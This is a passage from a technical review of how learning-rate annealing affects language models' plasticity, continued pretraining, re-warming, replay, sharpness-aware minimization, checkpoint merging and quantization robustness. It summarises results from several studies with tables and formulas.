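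*FIRE* (2026), a paper on partly reinitializing networks, makes a similar comparison for continued pretraining. The longer the first stage lasted, the higher the loss the language model reached in the second. Resetting all the weights was still worse, because the model lost everything it had learned. A high second-stage learning rate does similar harm if it works by erasing what the model learned in the first stage. A language model can't relearn its pretraining from a few thousand example conversations, whereas an image classifier can relearn its first 25,000 photographs from the full dataset.

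### Plasticity loss in models of up to 314 million parameters

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same decline in GPT-style models of eight sizes. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times with newly sampled text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language outside the cycle. They measured the area under the copy's validation loss curve, which is larger when the copy learns more slowly. The learning rate was constant apart from a short warmup at the start of each language.

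Every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese less well. The table shows when this started. Its parameter counts exclude the embeddings, which convert tokens into lists of numbers.

| Parameters | Languages trained on before the decline | Total tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 6 | 30 billion | 6,100 |
| 12M | 6 | 30 billion | 2,500 |
| 27M | 16 | 80 billion | 2,900 |
| 39M | 18 | 90 billion | 2,300 |
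| 53M | 54 | 270 billion | 5,000 |
| 83M | 54 | 270 billion | 3,200 |
| 106M | 62 | 310 billion | 2,900 |
| 314M | 118 | 590 billion | 1,900 |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fit these results with $T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$, where $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline and $P$ is the number of parameters. An exponent below 1 means that doubling the model's size less than doubles $T$, and they conclude that scale alone won't prevent plasticity loss. The exponent's standard error is 0.10. With eight models, that gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 1.08, so $T$ could also be proportional to model size.

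Extended to 1 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this is close to where Springer and colleagues saw catastrophic overtraining in OLMo-1B. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because OLMo-1B was trained with a falling learning rate and the two groups measured different things.

The effects are also small. Before its decline, the 314-million-parameter model had improved on its first Vietnamese result by only a little over 1.5%. In the 5-million-parameter model, changing which language came just before the Vietnamese test shifted the result by about as much. To reduce this noise, the researchers used only three of the eight languages for their detailed estimates and averaged neighboring tests.

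The measure mixes starting loss with speed of improvement, so a model that starts with a higher loss on Vietnamese gets a larger area even if it then improves just as fast. The researchers also chose one learning rate for each model size, based on short runs in English, and report no separate tuning for the Vietnamese tests. The weights tended to grow during training, so some later checkpoints might have learned faster with a higher learning rate.

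Weight growth can't be the whole explanation. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles while learning got worse. The share of inactive units did not track the decline either. Inactive units made up more than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, but in the 12-million-parameter model their share did not trend upward after the fifth cycle, even though learning kept getting worse.

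The three models of 5, 12 and 27 million parameters also trained on a mix of all eight languages, and they too eventually learned Vietnamese less well. The decline therefore does not require abrupt changes of language. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter, to fall back to its level at the first test. These runs strengthen the case that long training has an effect even without annealing, although they measure how well a model learns, not how much it forgets.

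### Annealing and early training on narrow data

The warm-start gap and the decline over thousands of ImageNet tasks also occurred with constant learning rates. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) reports related lasting damage in networks trained on blurred photographs and then on sharp ones for 160 epochs. If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high. Turning the images upside down in the first stage did little lasting harm, so the damage seems to depend on what the early data leave out. The damage from blurring also appeared at a constant learning rate, but took longer to develop.

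Annealing is therefore not necessary for a network to lose plasticity. It might still make the loss of plasticity worse, but few of the older studies vary how the first stage ends. Berariu and colleagues used three first-stage learning rates but held each constant. Han and colleagues pretrained 1-billion-parameter language models at three learning rates, but only to check whether higher weight decay helped fine-tuning at each rate, and it did.

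The most closely related study is *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* by You, Wang and colleagues (2019). They trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet, lowering the learning rate twice, and fine-tuned a checkpoint from each of the three stages on four other image datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Checkpoint | ImageNet, before fine-tuning | General objects | Birds | Indoor scenes | Sketches |
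|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate | 54.0 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 77.8 |
| After the first drop | 69.3 | 82.7 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 79.9 |
| After the second drop | 75.9 | 84.2 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 80.6 |

The most annealed checkpoint did best on every dataset, except that an earlier checkpoint won by 0.4 points on sketches when You et al. kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only a new classifier on top. They emphasize that each point gained on ImageNet after the second learning rate drop brought a smaller gain on the new tasks than each point gained after the first. They argue that a low learning rate leads the network to learn more complex patterns, which transfer less well, and they recommend releasing checkpoints from different stages of pretraining.

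These results count against the idea that annealing makes a network less plastic, but the later checkpoints had also trained for longer, and You and colleagues did not measure forgetting. Annealing may also help image networks more than language models. The second learning rate drop raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.6 points, while Yano and colleagues saw a gain of less than a point at 8 billion parameters. The larger gain could outweigh a moderate loss of plasticity that the smaller one might not.

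None of these studies changes only the final learning rate of the first stage while keeping its data and length the same. Most of the older evidence comes from long or repeated training, often on a small or incomplete sample of the data, and gives little reason to think that annealing by itself makes a network lose plasticity. The experiments of Pawlak and of Lyle and colleagues point to a narrower problem when the next stage continues at the low learning rate where the previous one ended.

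## Continued pretraining from an annealed checkpoint

Developers who continue pretraining a finished language model on new text, such as a newer web crawl or another language, have to choose a learning rate. If they resume at the low rate where training stopped, the model adapts slowly. If they raise the rate again (re-warming), the loss jumps and the model forgets more of the old text. They could avoid this tradeoff by starting from a checkpoint saved before the decay phase, but most open models are released only in annealed form.

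### Re-warming and replay

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) measured both drawbacks in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, while a cosine schedule lowered the learning rate from $3\times10^{-4}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$. They then continued pretraining on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web text.

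Runs that kept the learning rate at $3\times10^{-5}$ forgot the least but also learned the least on German. Re-warming and then annealing again gave the lowest loss on the new text. A second peak of $6\times10^{-4}$ led to slightly more learning and more forgetting than one of $1.5\times10^{-4}$. The length of the warmup hardly mattered. After 50 billion tokens, runs with no warmup performed much like runs that spent 2% of their steps on it.

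Some of the forgetting occurred even without new text. When Ibrahim and colleagues continued training on the Pile, re-warming to $3\times10^{-4}$ raised the Pile loss by up to 0.1, and re-warming to $6\times10^{-4}$ raised it by up to 0.2. When they trained on SlimPajama instead, the same two schedules raised it by up to 0.35 and 0.45. The change of text seems to add about 0.25 in either case to the increase from re-warming. Every run also began with a fresh optimizer, but the run that stayed at the low rate showed no such jump, so the reset can't be the main cause.

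To counter forgetting, they used replay, mixing some of the old text into the new. They kept the total number of tokens fixed, so each replayed token replaced a new one. Replay made up 5% of the tokens for SlimPajama and 25% for German. The table compares final losses with those of models trained from scratch on both collections.

| Model and new text | Pile: no replay | Pile: replay | Pile: from scratch | New text: no replay | New text: replay | New text: from scratch |
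|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405M, SlimPajama | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.51 | 2.53 |
| 405M, German | 3.56 | 2.33 | 2.26 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| 10B, SlimPajama | 1.98 | 1.79 | 1.72 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

With replay, the updated models' average loss over old and new text was within 0.02 of the retrained models'. Updating took half as many tokens as retraining for SlimPajama and 40% as many for German. Even 1% replay lowered the Pile loss after training on German from 3.56 to 2.83.

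These models also showed no sign of the warm-start gap found in image networks. A 405-million-parameter model trained only on SlimPajama reached a loss of 2.53 on that dataset, while the updated model without replay reached 2.50. The corresponding losses on German were 1.17 and 1.11. An annealed model can evidently learn new text well when trained with a high learning rate on hundreds of billions of tokens. An unannealed model might have learned it better still, but Ibrahim and colleagues updated only annealed checkpoints.

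Re-warming the learning rate still hurts performance at first. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a web page retrieval model trained in several rounds, with the learning rate re-warmed to $10^{-4}$ for each. The share of searches that ranked the right page first fell by 4.6 points at the start of the second round and 3.6 at the start of the third, before recovering.

### A loss law for annealing

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, found a formula that predicts the loss at every step from the learning rates so far:

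$$L=L_0+A\,S_1^{-\alpha}-C\,S_2$$

$$S_1=\sum_{k=1}^{s}\eta_k,\qquad S_2=\sum_{k=1}^{s}\frac{1-\lambda^{s-k+1}}{1-\lambda}\,\bigl(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k\bigr)$$

The forward area $S_1$ is the sum of all learning rates up to step $s$, a rough measure of how far training has moved the weights. The annealing area $S_2$ grows when the learning rate falls and shrinks when it rises. In the river valley picture, $S_1$ corresponds to distance traveled down the river and $S_2$ to how far the model has settled from the walls toward the water. Settling takes time, and the factor $\lambda=0.999$ spreads the effect of each change over a few thousand steps.

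For a model with 594 million parameters and a peak rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, they fitted

$$L=2.628+0.429\,S_1^{-0.550}-0.411\,S_2$$

to two runs of 20,000 steps, one constant and one cosine. The formula then predicted losses in runs of 60,000 steps under other schedules with an average error of about 0.2%. One of those schedules re-warmed several times, which neither of the fitted runs had done.

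A drop in the learning rate eventually adds $1/(1-\lambda)=1{,}000$ times its size to $S_2$. Annealing from $2\times10^{-4}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$ therefore adds 0.18 to $S_2$, which lowers the loss by 0.074. Re-warming to the peak raises the loss by the same 0.074. This is close to the 0.1 rise that Ibrahim and colleagues saw on unchanged text, although their model and learning rates were different.

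The same formula shows the disadvantage of starting from an annealed checkpoint. Suppose two models train for 40,000 steps. One keeps its learning rate at $2\times10^{-4}$ throughout, so $S_1=8.0$ and $S_2=0$. The other starts to decay its rate after 30,000 steps and reaches $2\times10^{-5}$ by the end, so $S_1=7.1$ and $S_2=0.162$. Both then continue on the same kind of text while the rate falls linearly to zero, over either 2,000 or 40,000 further steps. For simplicity, re-warming takes a single step.

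| Start of the second stage | Loss before | After 2,000 steps | After 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannealed, from $2\times10^{-4}$ | 2.765 | 2.716 | 2.657 |
| Annealed, from $2\times10^{-5}$ | 2.707 | 2.696 | 2.688 |
| Annealed, re-warmed to $2\times10^{-4}$ | 2.707 | 2.716 | 2.662 |

Staying at the low rate is the best choice in the short run. Over 40,000 steps it is the worst, because the forward area grows only from 7.1 to 7.5, while re-warming raises it to 11.1. The re-warmed model finishes 0.005 behind the unannealed one, about the size of the formula's typical error.

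Under this law, an annealed model permanently loses only the forward area it gave up during its decay phase. The formula has no term that makes the model less adaptable or more fragile.

### Loss potential

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, extended the law to a change of text. With $\text{pt}$ for pretraining and $\text{cpt}$ for continued pretraining, it becomes

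$$L=L_0+A\,(S_1^{\text{pt}}+S_1^{\text{cpt}})^{-\alpha}-C_1S_2^{\text{pt}}-C_2S_2^{\text{cpt}}+B\left[1-(1+E\,S_1^{\text{cpt}})^{-\beta}\right]$$

They fitted it separately to the loss on old and new text. The last term describes the shift from old to new text, which raises the loss on the old text and lowers it on the new, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Their models had 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and most experiments used the smallest. They pretrained on FineWeb, a large web dataset, with a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, then continued on either Knowledge-Pile, a set of knowledge-rich documents, or Pile of Law, a set of legal documents.

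Starting points can be compared by their loss potential, defined as the final pretraining learning rate divided by the peak rate. It is 1 for a model that never annealed, 0.1 for one that stopped at a tenth of the peak and 0 for one that annealed fully. In one experiment, each model resumed training at its own final rate, which then fell linearly to zero. Models with higher loss potential reached lower loss on the new text. But they also trained at higher rates in the second stage, so this result partly repeats the finding that a very low rate slows learning.

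A second experiment removes that difference by re-warming every model to the same learning rate, such as 10% of the pretraining peak. Models with higher loss potential still ended with lower loss on the new text. This ordering was consistent, but Wang and colleagues published the comparison only as loss curves, so the size of the effect is not known precisely.

They attribute this partly to $C_2$ often being larger than $C_1$ for the new text, which means that annealing lowers the loss on that text more if it happens while the model is training on it. In one of their published fits, though, the two coefficients are almost equal, at 0.285 for annealing in pretraining and about 0.28 for annealing later. With equal coefficients, an unannealed start is better only because of its larger forward area, as in the worked example, and its advantage should be small when every model re-warms to the same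 rate.

Wang and colleagues advise developers to release a version with high loss potential for others to build on. However, when the researchers used their law to minimize a weighted average of the changes in loss on the old and new text, the best loss potential fell as the weight on the old text rose. A hospital that wants only a medical model should therefore start from a less annealed checkpoint than a company that wants to add medicine to a general assistant.

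Their results also matter for the dispute over catastrophic overtraining. When they switched to the new text at different points along a constant-rate run, the loss on the old text rose along nearly the same curve each time, so longer pretraining did not visibly make these small models forget faster while the rate stayed high. The extended law also closely fits runs with annealed pretraining, without a term for added fragility. However, a close fit to whole loss curves could still miss a difference of a few hundredths, the size of the effect at issue in the SFT comparisons.

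Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, give the same advice based on a more dramatic result. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, including repeated passes over a set of 4 million tokens of code, mathematics or instructions. The standard version annealed the learning rate on web text, then re-warmed it for the target data with a fresh optimizer. The other version used a single WSD schedule across both kinds of data. To match the loss of the single-schedule run, the standard version would have needed 9.9 times as much target data for code, 6.4 times for mathematics and 2.8 times for instructions.

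They also tried a single schedule that annealed throughout training, so the rate was already low when the target data arrived. For mathematics, it needed 28 times as much data as the WSD run. Re-warming an annealed model was therefore about 4.5 times as data-efficient as continuing at a low rate, and not annealing before the switch was more efficient than either.

Kotha and Liang attribute the gain over standard fine-tuning to keeping the optimizer's state and avoiding re-warming. The two versions also had different schedules on the web text, so annealing may account for only part of the gain. They measured loss only on the target data, so their results don't show how much the models forgot.

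### When re-warming does not help

Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, reached the opposite conclusion about re-warming. They trained a 15-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, already pretrained on 8 trillion tokens, on 300 billion more. The best schedule started at the final pretraining rate, $4.5\times10^{-5}$, and fell a hundredfold. Every version with a warmup scored lower. The "planned rate" in the table is the rate pretraining would have reached if its schedule had covered the extra tokens from the start.

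| Start of the second stage | Average of four benchmarks | Multilingual mathematics | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warmup, from $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | 55.7 | 45.2 | 59.2 |
| Warmup from half that rate to $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | 55.1 | 41.5 | 59.7 |
| Warmup to $6.75\times10^{-5}$ | 54.8 | 42.3 | 59.0 |
| Warmup from zero to the planned rate | 54.9 | 42.5 | 59.0 |

The lead comes almost entirely from the mathematics benchmark. On the other three, one of the warmup schedules did slightly better. Parmar and colleagues also report no repeat runs, so the evidence that warmup does harm is weak, but there is no sign that it helped.

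This conflicts less with the other experiments than it seems to, because the learning rate had fallen only tenfold in pretraining. The run without a warmup therefore began at 10% of the original peak, the level that Wang and colleagues give as an example of re-warming. The highest warmup reached only 15% of the peak. The study did not test a return to the full peak, a start from a fully annealed model, or a start from an unannealed one.

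Nearly all of the new data also came from the pretraining sources, in different proportions, and the rest was 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers. A model that already predicts this kind of text well benefits less from large steps. The 300 billion tokens were also less than 4% of what the model had already been trained on, so even a high learning rate would have added little to its forward area. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, doubled the amount of training in their English experiments.

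A low learning rate was enough for the model to learn from question-and-answer data. Parmar and colleagues got their best average score, 56.1, by switching to a data mix that included this data only after the learning rate had dropped to about $9\times10^{-6}$, a fifth of its starting value. Using that mix from the first step gave 52.8. The small question-and-answer set would have repeated more often in that run, so the learning rate may not be the only reason for the lower score.

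Two of Parmar and colleagues' other findings look less general. WSD scored much lower than cosine (52.8 against 55.7), and they suspect that a model should keep the type of schedule it was pretrained with. But *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) reports that WSD matched or beat cosine at every peak learning rate up to the chosen one, in continued pretraining of a 2.6-billion-parameter model. Parmar and colleagues also found that restoring the old optimizer state made a negligible difference. That weakens one of Kotha and Liang's two explanations, at least for a large model with many steps to rebuild the state.

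### Schedules that never fully anneal

A developer who expects to keep updating a model can avoid re-warming the learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues propose an "infinite" schedule, in which the rate warms up once, decays to an intermediate value and then stays constant across all later datasets. For each release, a copy of the model branches off and anneals quickly to a low rate. When new data arrive, training resumes from the checkpoint before the branch.

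Ibrahim and colleagues tested this schedule with 405-million-parameter models on three successive portions of SlimPajama, each with 100 billion tokens. The losses were about the same as with a new cosine cycle for each portion, and the schedule offered the same flexibility as WSD. All three portions came from the same source, so there was little to forget. They warn that the schedule could fall behind over a longer series of updates.

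*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) reports a harder test that trained a 570-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each of English web text, code and German text. The repeated cosine schedule raised the learning rate back to $3\times10^{-4}$ for every dataset, while the infinite schedules held it at $10^{-4}$ or $2\times10^{-4}$ between the first cooldown and the final anneal.

After the code stage, the average score on English benchmarks was 38.6 with repeated cosine, 40.1 with a constant $10^{-4}$ and 39.3 with a constant $2\times10^{-4}$. The lower constant rate learned code slightly less well. Replay removed much of the constant rates' advantage on English. When half of the second stage's data was old text, the scores were 46.4, 46.4 and 46.8, in the same order. After the German stage, all three schedules averaged 28.1 on German benchmarks.

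The lower peak may account for some of the reduced forgetting, since Ibrahim and colleagues had found that lower peaks cause less forgetting. This objection applies less to the version at $2\times10^{-4}$, because its constant rate was above the cosine schedule's average of $1.65\times10^{-4}$ and it still ended the code stage with lower loss on the English text.

Several developers now do something similar. Ibrahim and colleagues point to DeepSeek-Coder-V2, whose developers took a DeepSeek-V2 checkpoint from before annealing and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens with 30% replay. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model whose effective learning rate fell about fivefold over 439 billion tokens, on a schedule with no fixed endpoint, before a long linear decay. Its developers chose this schedule so they could extend training or change the data before the final decay.

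It is sometimes better to anneal an earlier checkpoint than the latest one. In the Shopify project, scores on search tasks tended to worsen late in the constant phase because the search data were limited. The team tested several checkpoints, picked the best and started the decay from there.

### Setting the rate for a finished model

Teams that build on someone else's model usually have to start from annealed weights. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters adapted two open Qwen models, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, to law, tax and journalism. Both models had already been post-trained, so further training could erode their conversational and reasoning skills as well as their general knowledge.

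For each size, the team did short pilot runs and chose the peak learning rate with the lowest stable training loss. Very high rates made training unstable, and very low ones reduced the loss too slowly. After a warmup, the rate fell with the inverse square root of the step count. Like a constant rate, this schedule doesn't depend on the length of the run. Over the last 20% of the 200 billion tokens, the rate fell linearly to its minimum. About a third of the data was replay.

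A lower rate would have reduced forgetting, but Chen and colleagues found that it weakened learning in the new fields about as much. The same was true of shorter training. They got better results by training hard and then averaging the weights with those from before continued pretraining:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+a\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

The team varied the peak rate from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$, the length from 20 to 200 billion tokens and the share $a$ to find the best combination, and gave each merged model the same post-training. High rates and long runs, followed by a merge that kept only a small part of the change, gave better results than lower rates and shorter runs, both in the target fields and on general ability. Merging is therefore another way for a developer with an annealed model to limit forgetting after training at a high learning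 rate. The team did not compare annealed with unannealed starting points, and could not have done so with the released weights.

### From continued pretraining to SFT

These results are weak evidence about SFT, because continued pretraining mainly changes the subject or language of the documents, while SFT replaces documents with prompts and answers. Wang and colleagues fitted their shift term to collections of documents, so it may not describe a shift to conversations.

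SFT also takes far fewer steps. In the worked example, the annealed model at a low rate still had lower loss after 2,000 steps, and the unannealed model overtook it only in the longer run. If SFT followed the same law, skipping the decay phase would often leave a model with higher loss after a short run. But Yano and colleagues found that models pretrained without a decay phase had better average scores after SFT, so loss potential alone probably doesn't explain their result.

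SFT usually ends with an anneal of its own, so an unannealed model could gain some of the benefit of the decay phase it missed while it learns to follow instructions. In one fit by Wang and colleagues, annealing on new text lowered the loss on the old text almost as much as annealing during pretraining did, with coefficients of 0.263 and 0.280. Measuring pretraining loss before and after SFT would show whether SFT has this effect.

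The two kinds of study also measure different outcomes. Wang and colleagues measured validation loss, while Yano and colleagues measured benchmark scores, which did not follow the order of pretraining loss even before SFT. Kotha and Liang's instruction experiment comes closest to connecting the two, since it used SFT-style data and found an advantage for the unbroken schedule. But that advantage was the smallest among their three target datasets, and it was also measured in loss.

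Replay has more direct support. In Kotha and Liang's small models, mixing web text into ordinary fine-tuning lowered the loss on the new task as much as using 1.9 times the instruction data would have. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites, mixing in general chat data raised its accuracy by up to 4.5%. Replay, which is usually used to protect old abilities, improved the new one here even though the model had almost certainly been annealed.

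## Changing the final phase of pretraining

Annealing lowers the loss by letting the weights settle toward the river at the bottom of the loss valley, but it also weakens the noise that keeps them out of the valley's narrow stretches. If these effects are separate, developers should be able to get the lower loss without the fragility. Researchers have tried two ways to do this. One method keeps the decay phase but steers the optimizer away from sharp regions, and the other keeps the learning rate high and averages out the noise afterward.

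### Sharpness-aware minimization

Watts and colleagues steered the optimizer with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which replaces the ordinary training step with three operations:

1. Compute the gradient on a batch of text at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a fixed distance $\rho$ along that gradient, to a nearby point where the loss is higher.
3. Compute the gradient at the new point, go back to the original weights and use this second gradient to take the downhill step.

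In symbols,

$$\epsilon_t=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t+\epsilon_t)$$

Watts and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.05 and passed the second gradient to AdamW, which rescaled it as usual. Each SAM step takes about twice as long as an ordinary step, because SAM computes two gradients, one after the other, and computing gradients takes nearly all the time in a training step.

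The valley model suggests why SAM should help during annealing in particular. With river height $r(y)$ and wall curvature $\gamma(y)$, the slope along the river at distance $x$ from it is $r'(y)+\tfrac12\gamma'(y)x^2$, and the second term pushes the model toward flatter stretches. SAM measures the slope a distance $\rho$ farther up the wall, where it is $r'(y)+\tfrac12\gamma'(y)(x+\rho)^2$. Annealing shrinks $x$ but not $\rho$, so the push weakens less under SAM. For example, if a hundredfold cut in the learning rate brings $x$ down from 0.05 to 0.005, the ordinary push falls by 99%, while the push under SAM with $\rho = 0.05$ falls by about 70%.

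In the 60-million-parameter models, SAM cut forgetting on code by 80% when used throughout pretraining. SAM also gave better frontiers than AdamW at 20 and 150 million parameters, and its advantage did not shrink as the models grew. The comparison slightly favors AdamW, because Watts and colleagues tuned the pretraining learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM. SAM's benefit also added to that of elastic weight consolidation, a fine-tuning method that penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for earlier abilities.

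These comparisons match the number of tokens, not the compute. With the compute used for a full SAM run, a developer could train with AdamW on twice as much text. That would improve the base model but probably not its resistance to fine-tuning, since the AdamW models became more fragile on several datasets as pretraining got longer.

### Using SAM only at the end

Running SAM only during the decay phase avoids most of its extra compute. Watts and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter model with AdamW through warmup and the constant phase, then switched to SAM for the last 10% of training, which raised compute by about 10% instead of 100%. When they fine-tuned on code, this model's frontier was better everywhere than that of a model annealed with AdamW, and the switch recovered much of the benefit of using SAM throughout. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites a similar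 earlier finding by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who got about the same improvement from late SAM as from SAM throughout training.

The larger test used OLMo 2 1B. Watts and colleagues started from the checkpoint at the end of its 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and ran mid-training on 50 billion tokens twice, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The learning rate fell linearly in both runs. SAM computes a second gradient at each step, which added a little over 1% to the model's total training compute.

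On ten benchmarks, the SAM model averaged 42.9 and the AdamW model 43.2. This gap may be noise, because it is smaller than the gap between the AdamW model and the Allen Institute's own version, which scored 43.7 after nearly the same recipe. Watts and colleagues then fine-tuned both models at 20 learning rates and compared their benchmark scores at equal loss on the new task. The SAM model's score dropped 31% less than the AdamW model's after fine-tuning on MetaMath and 22% less on StackMathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, and 35% less on Tülu 3. They measured every drop from 43.2, so the SAM model's drops include the 0.3 points by which it started lower.

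Watts and colleagues report the results for the fourth dataset, MusicPile, inconsistently. They describe the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets when they present the results, but they give no percentage for music and conclude that forgetting there did not improve. That conclusion also reverses the order in the small models, where SAM had helped more on music than on Tülu 3. With one mid-training run per optimizer, it is hard to tell whether the benefit depends on the data differently at the larger size or whether some of these percentages would change in a repeat.

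SAM also has a poor record in pretraining. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025) compared it with AdamW at equal numbers of steps and found that SAM had slightly higher loss at every model size where training succeeded. At 1.2 billion parameters, SAM became numerically unstable. SAM does poorly partly because a language model can flatten its loss by becoming overconfident. The curvature of the loss with respect to a token's logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's predicted probability. The curvature falls from 0.21 at a probability of 70% to about 0.01 at 99%, whether or not the token is correct.

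Singh and colleagues therefore changed SAM so that it flattens how the outputs depend on the weights without changing the confidence of the predictions. They also rescaled the uphill move to match AdamW's steps. The table gives results for a model with 24 million parameters.

| Optimizer | Validation loss | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
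| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| SAM, rescaled | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
| SAM, rescaled and modified | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

Plain SAM had the lowest maximum eigenvalue but the worst loss, so low measured sharpness can be misleading. Watts and colleagues' results don't depend on measured sharpness, because they fine-tuned their models and measured the damage. Their 1-billion-parameter run may have stayed stable because it started from a trained model and used half the smallest $\rho$ that Singh and colleagues tried. The modified version of SAM might avoid the slight harm SAM does to the base model, but nobody has tested whether it reduces forgetting.

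Some versions need less computation. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) reuse the previous step's gradient to choose the uphill direction, so a run of $T$ steps needs $T+1$ gradients instead of $2T$. They build on Muon, whereas Watts and colleagues used only AdamW. This difference matters for current practice because developers have pretrained several frontier models with Muon or its variants, as Li and colleagues point out. So far, the language models in these Muon experiments have been small ones, such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia.

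### Averaging checkpoints instead of annealing

The other approach leaves the learning rate high to the end and averages the weights of the last few checkpoints. Tian and colleagues call this warmup-stable and merge (WSM). The average of checkpoints $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_k$ with weights $c_0,\dots,c_k$ that sum to one is

$$\hat\theta=\sum_{j=0}^{k}c_j\,\theta_j=\theta_0-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,g_i,\qquad w_i=\sum_{j=i}^{k}c_j$$

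where $g_i$ is the total update between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$. An update counts only in the checkpoints saved after it, so later updates count for less. With five checkpoints averaged equally, the four updates between them get weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which is a linear decay in steps. To imitate some other falling schedule, the developer sets $c_j=w_j-w_{j+1}$.

Although the algebra is exact, merging only approximates a real decay phase. Real decay computes each gradient at the annealed model's current position, while merging reuses gradients from a run that was still bouncing between the valley walls.

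Tian and colleagues tested WSM on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 1.4 billion of its 16.3 billion parameters for each token. After 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, they trained two branches on the same 400 billion tokens of selected data. They annealed the learning rate in one branch. In the other, they kept it constant and saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens for merging.

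The best merged model averaged 63.95 across the benchmarks, 1.3 points above the best annealed model's 62.67. The true lead is probably somewhat smaller, because both models were chosen by their scores on these same benchmarks and merging gave more candidates to choose from. The merged model also had a slightly higher language modeling loss, at 0.697 against 0.675. On ordinary pretraining data, merging only matched annealing.

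After five passes of identical SFT, the merged model scored 64.07 and the annealed model 62.90. The merged model was ahead in every category except code, where it trailed by 0.3 points. Its lead was almost as large as before SFT. If annealing had made the other model much more fragile, SFT should have widened the gap. The benchmarks before and after SFT differed, so a small widening could have gone unnoticed. Still, the simplest reading is that the merged model kept an advantage it already had.

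NVIDIA's results suggest that merging works best as a substitute for short decay phases. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that, in tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, merging beat annealing when it imitated a decay of about 500 billion tokens, but not when it imitated one of 1 or 1.5 trillion. This may be because the low-loss path that the model follows during training is curved. The average of checkpoints from a short stretch would then stay close to the path, but the average over a long stretch would cut across the curve and have a higher loss.

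NVIDIA annealed the full-size, 120-billion-parameter model over 5 trillion tokens, and by the end the merged checkpoints were no better than the ordinary ones. The team still chose a merge of checkpoints from the last 500 billion tokens as its final base model. It also merged checkpoints during the constant-learning-rate phase to estimate how good an annealed model would be, which can avoid trial decay runs that would use up to 16% of the pretraining compute.

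### Quantization as a test of brittleness

Researchers can use quantization to test brittleness without choosing a fine-tuning recipe. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, rounding it to one of 16 values at four bits or one of 8 at three bits. The model learns nothing new in the process, so any rise in loss is damage caused by the rounding.

If the allowed values are a distance $\delta$ apart and the rounding errors are independent, each error has a variance of $\delta^2/12$, and the quadratic formula gives an expected rise in loss of

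$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{12}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\frac{\delta^2}{24}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

Removing one bit roughly doubles $\delta$ and so quadruples the damage. Quantization methods usually choose $\delta$ separately for each small group of weights, based on the group's range. Larger weights then get proportionally larger errors, so weight size alone shouldn't make one model look more brittle than another.

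*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) applied this test to hundreds of checkpoints of models with up to 32 billion parameters, from six open projects. The paper used GPTQ, which rounds some weights and adjusts the others to compensate. In SmolLM3 3B, the relative rise in loss from quantization stayed nearly flat through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then jumped when the rate began to fall. In OLMo 2, it grew slowly under the cosine schedule of pretraining and quickly during the steep linear decay of mid-training.

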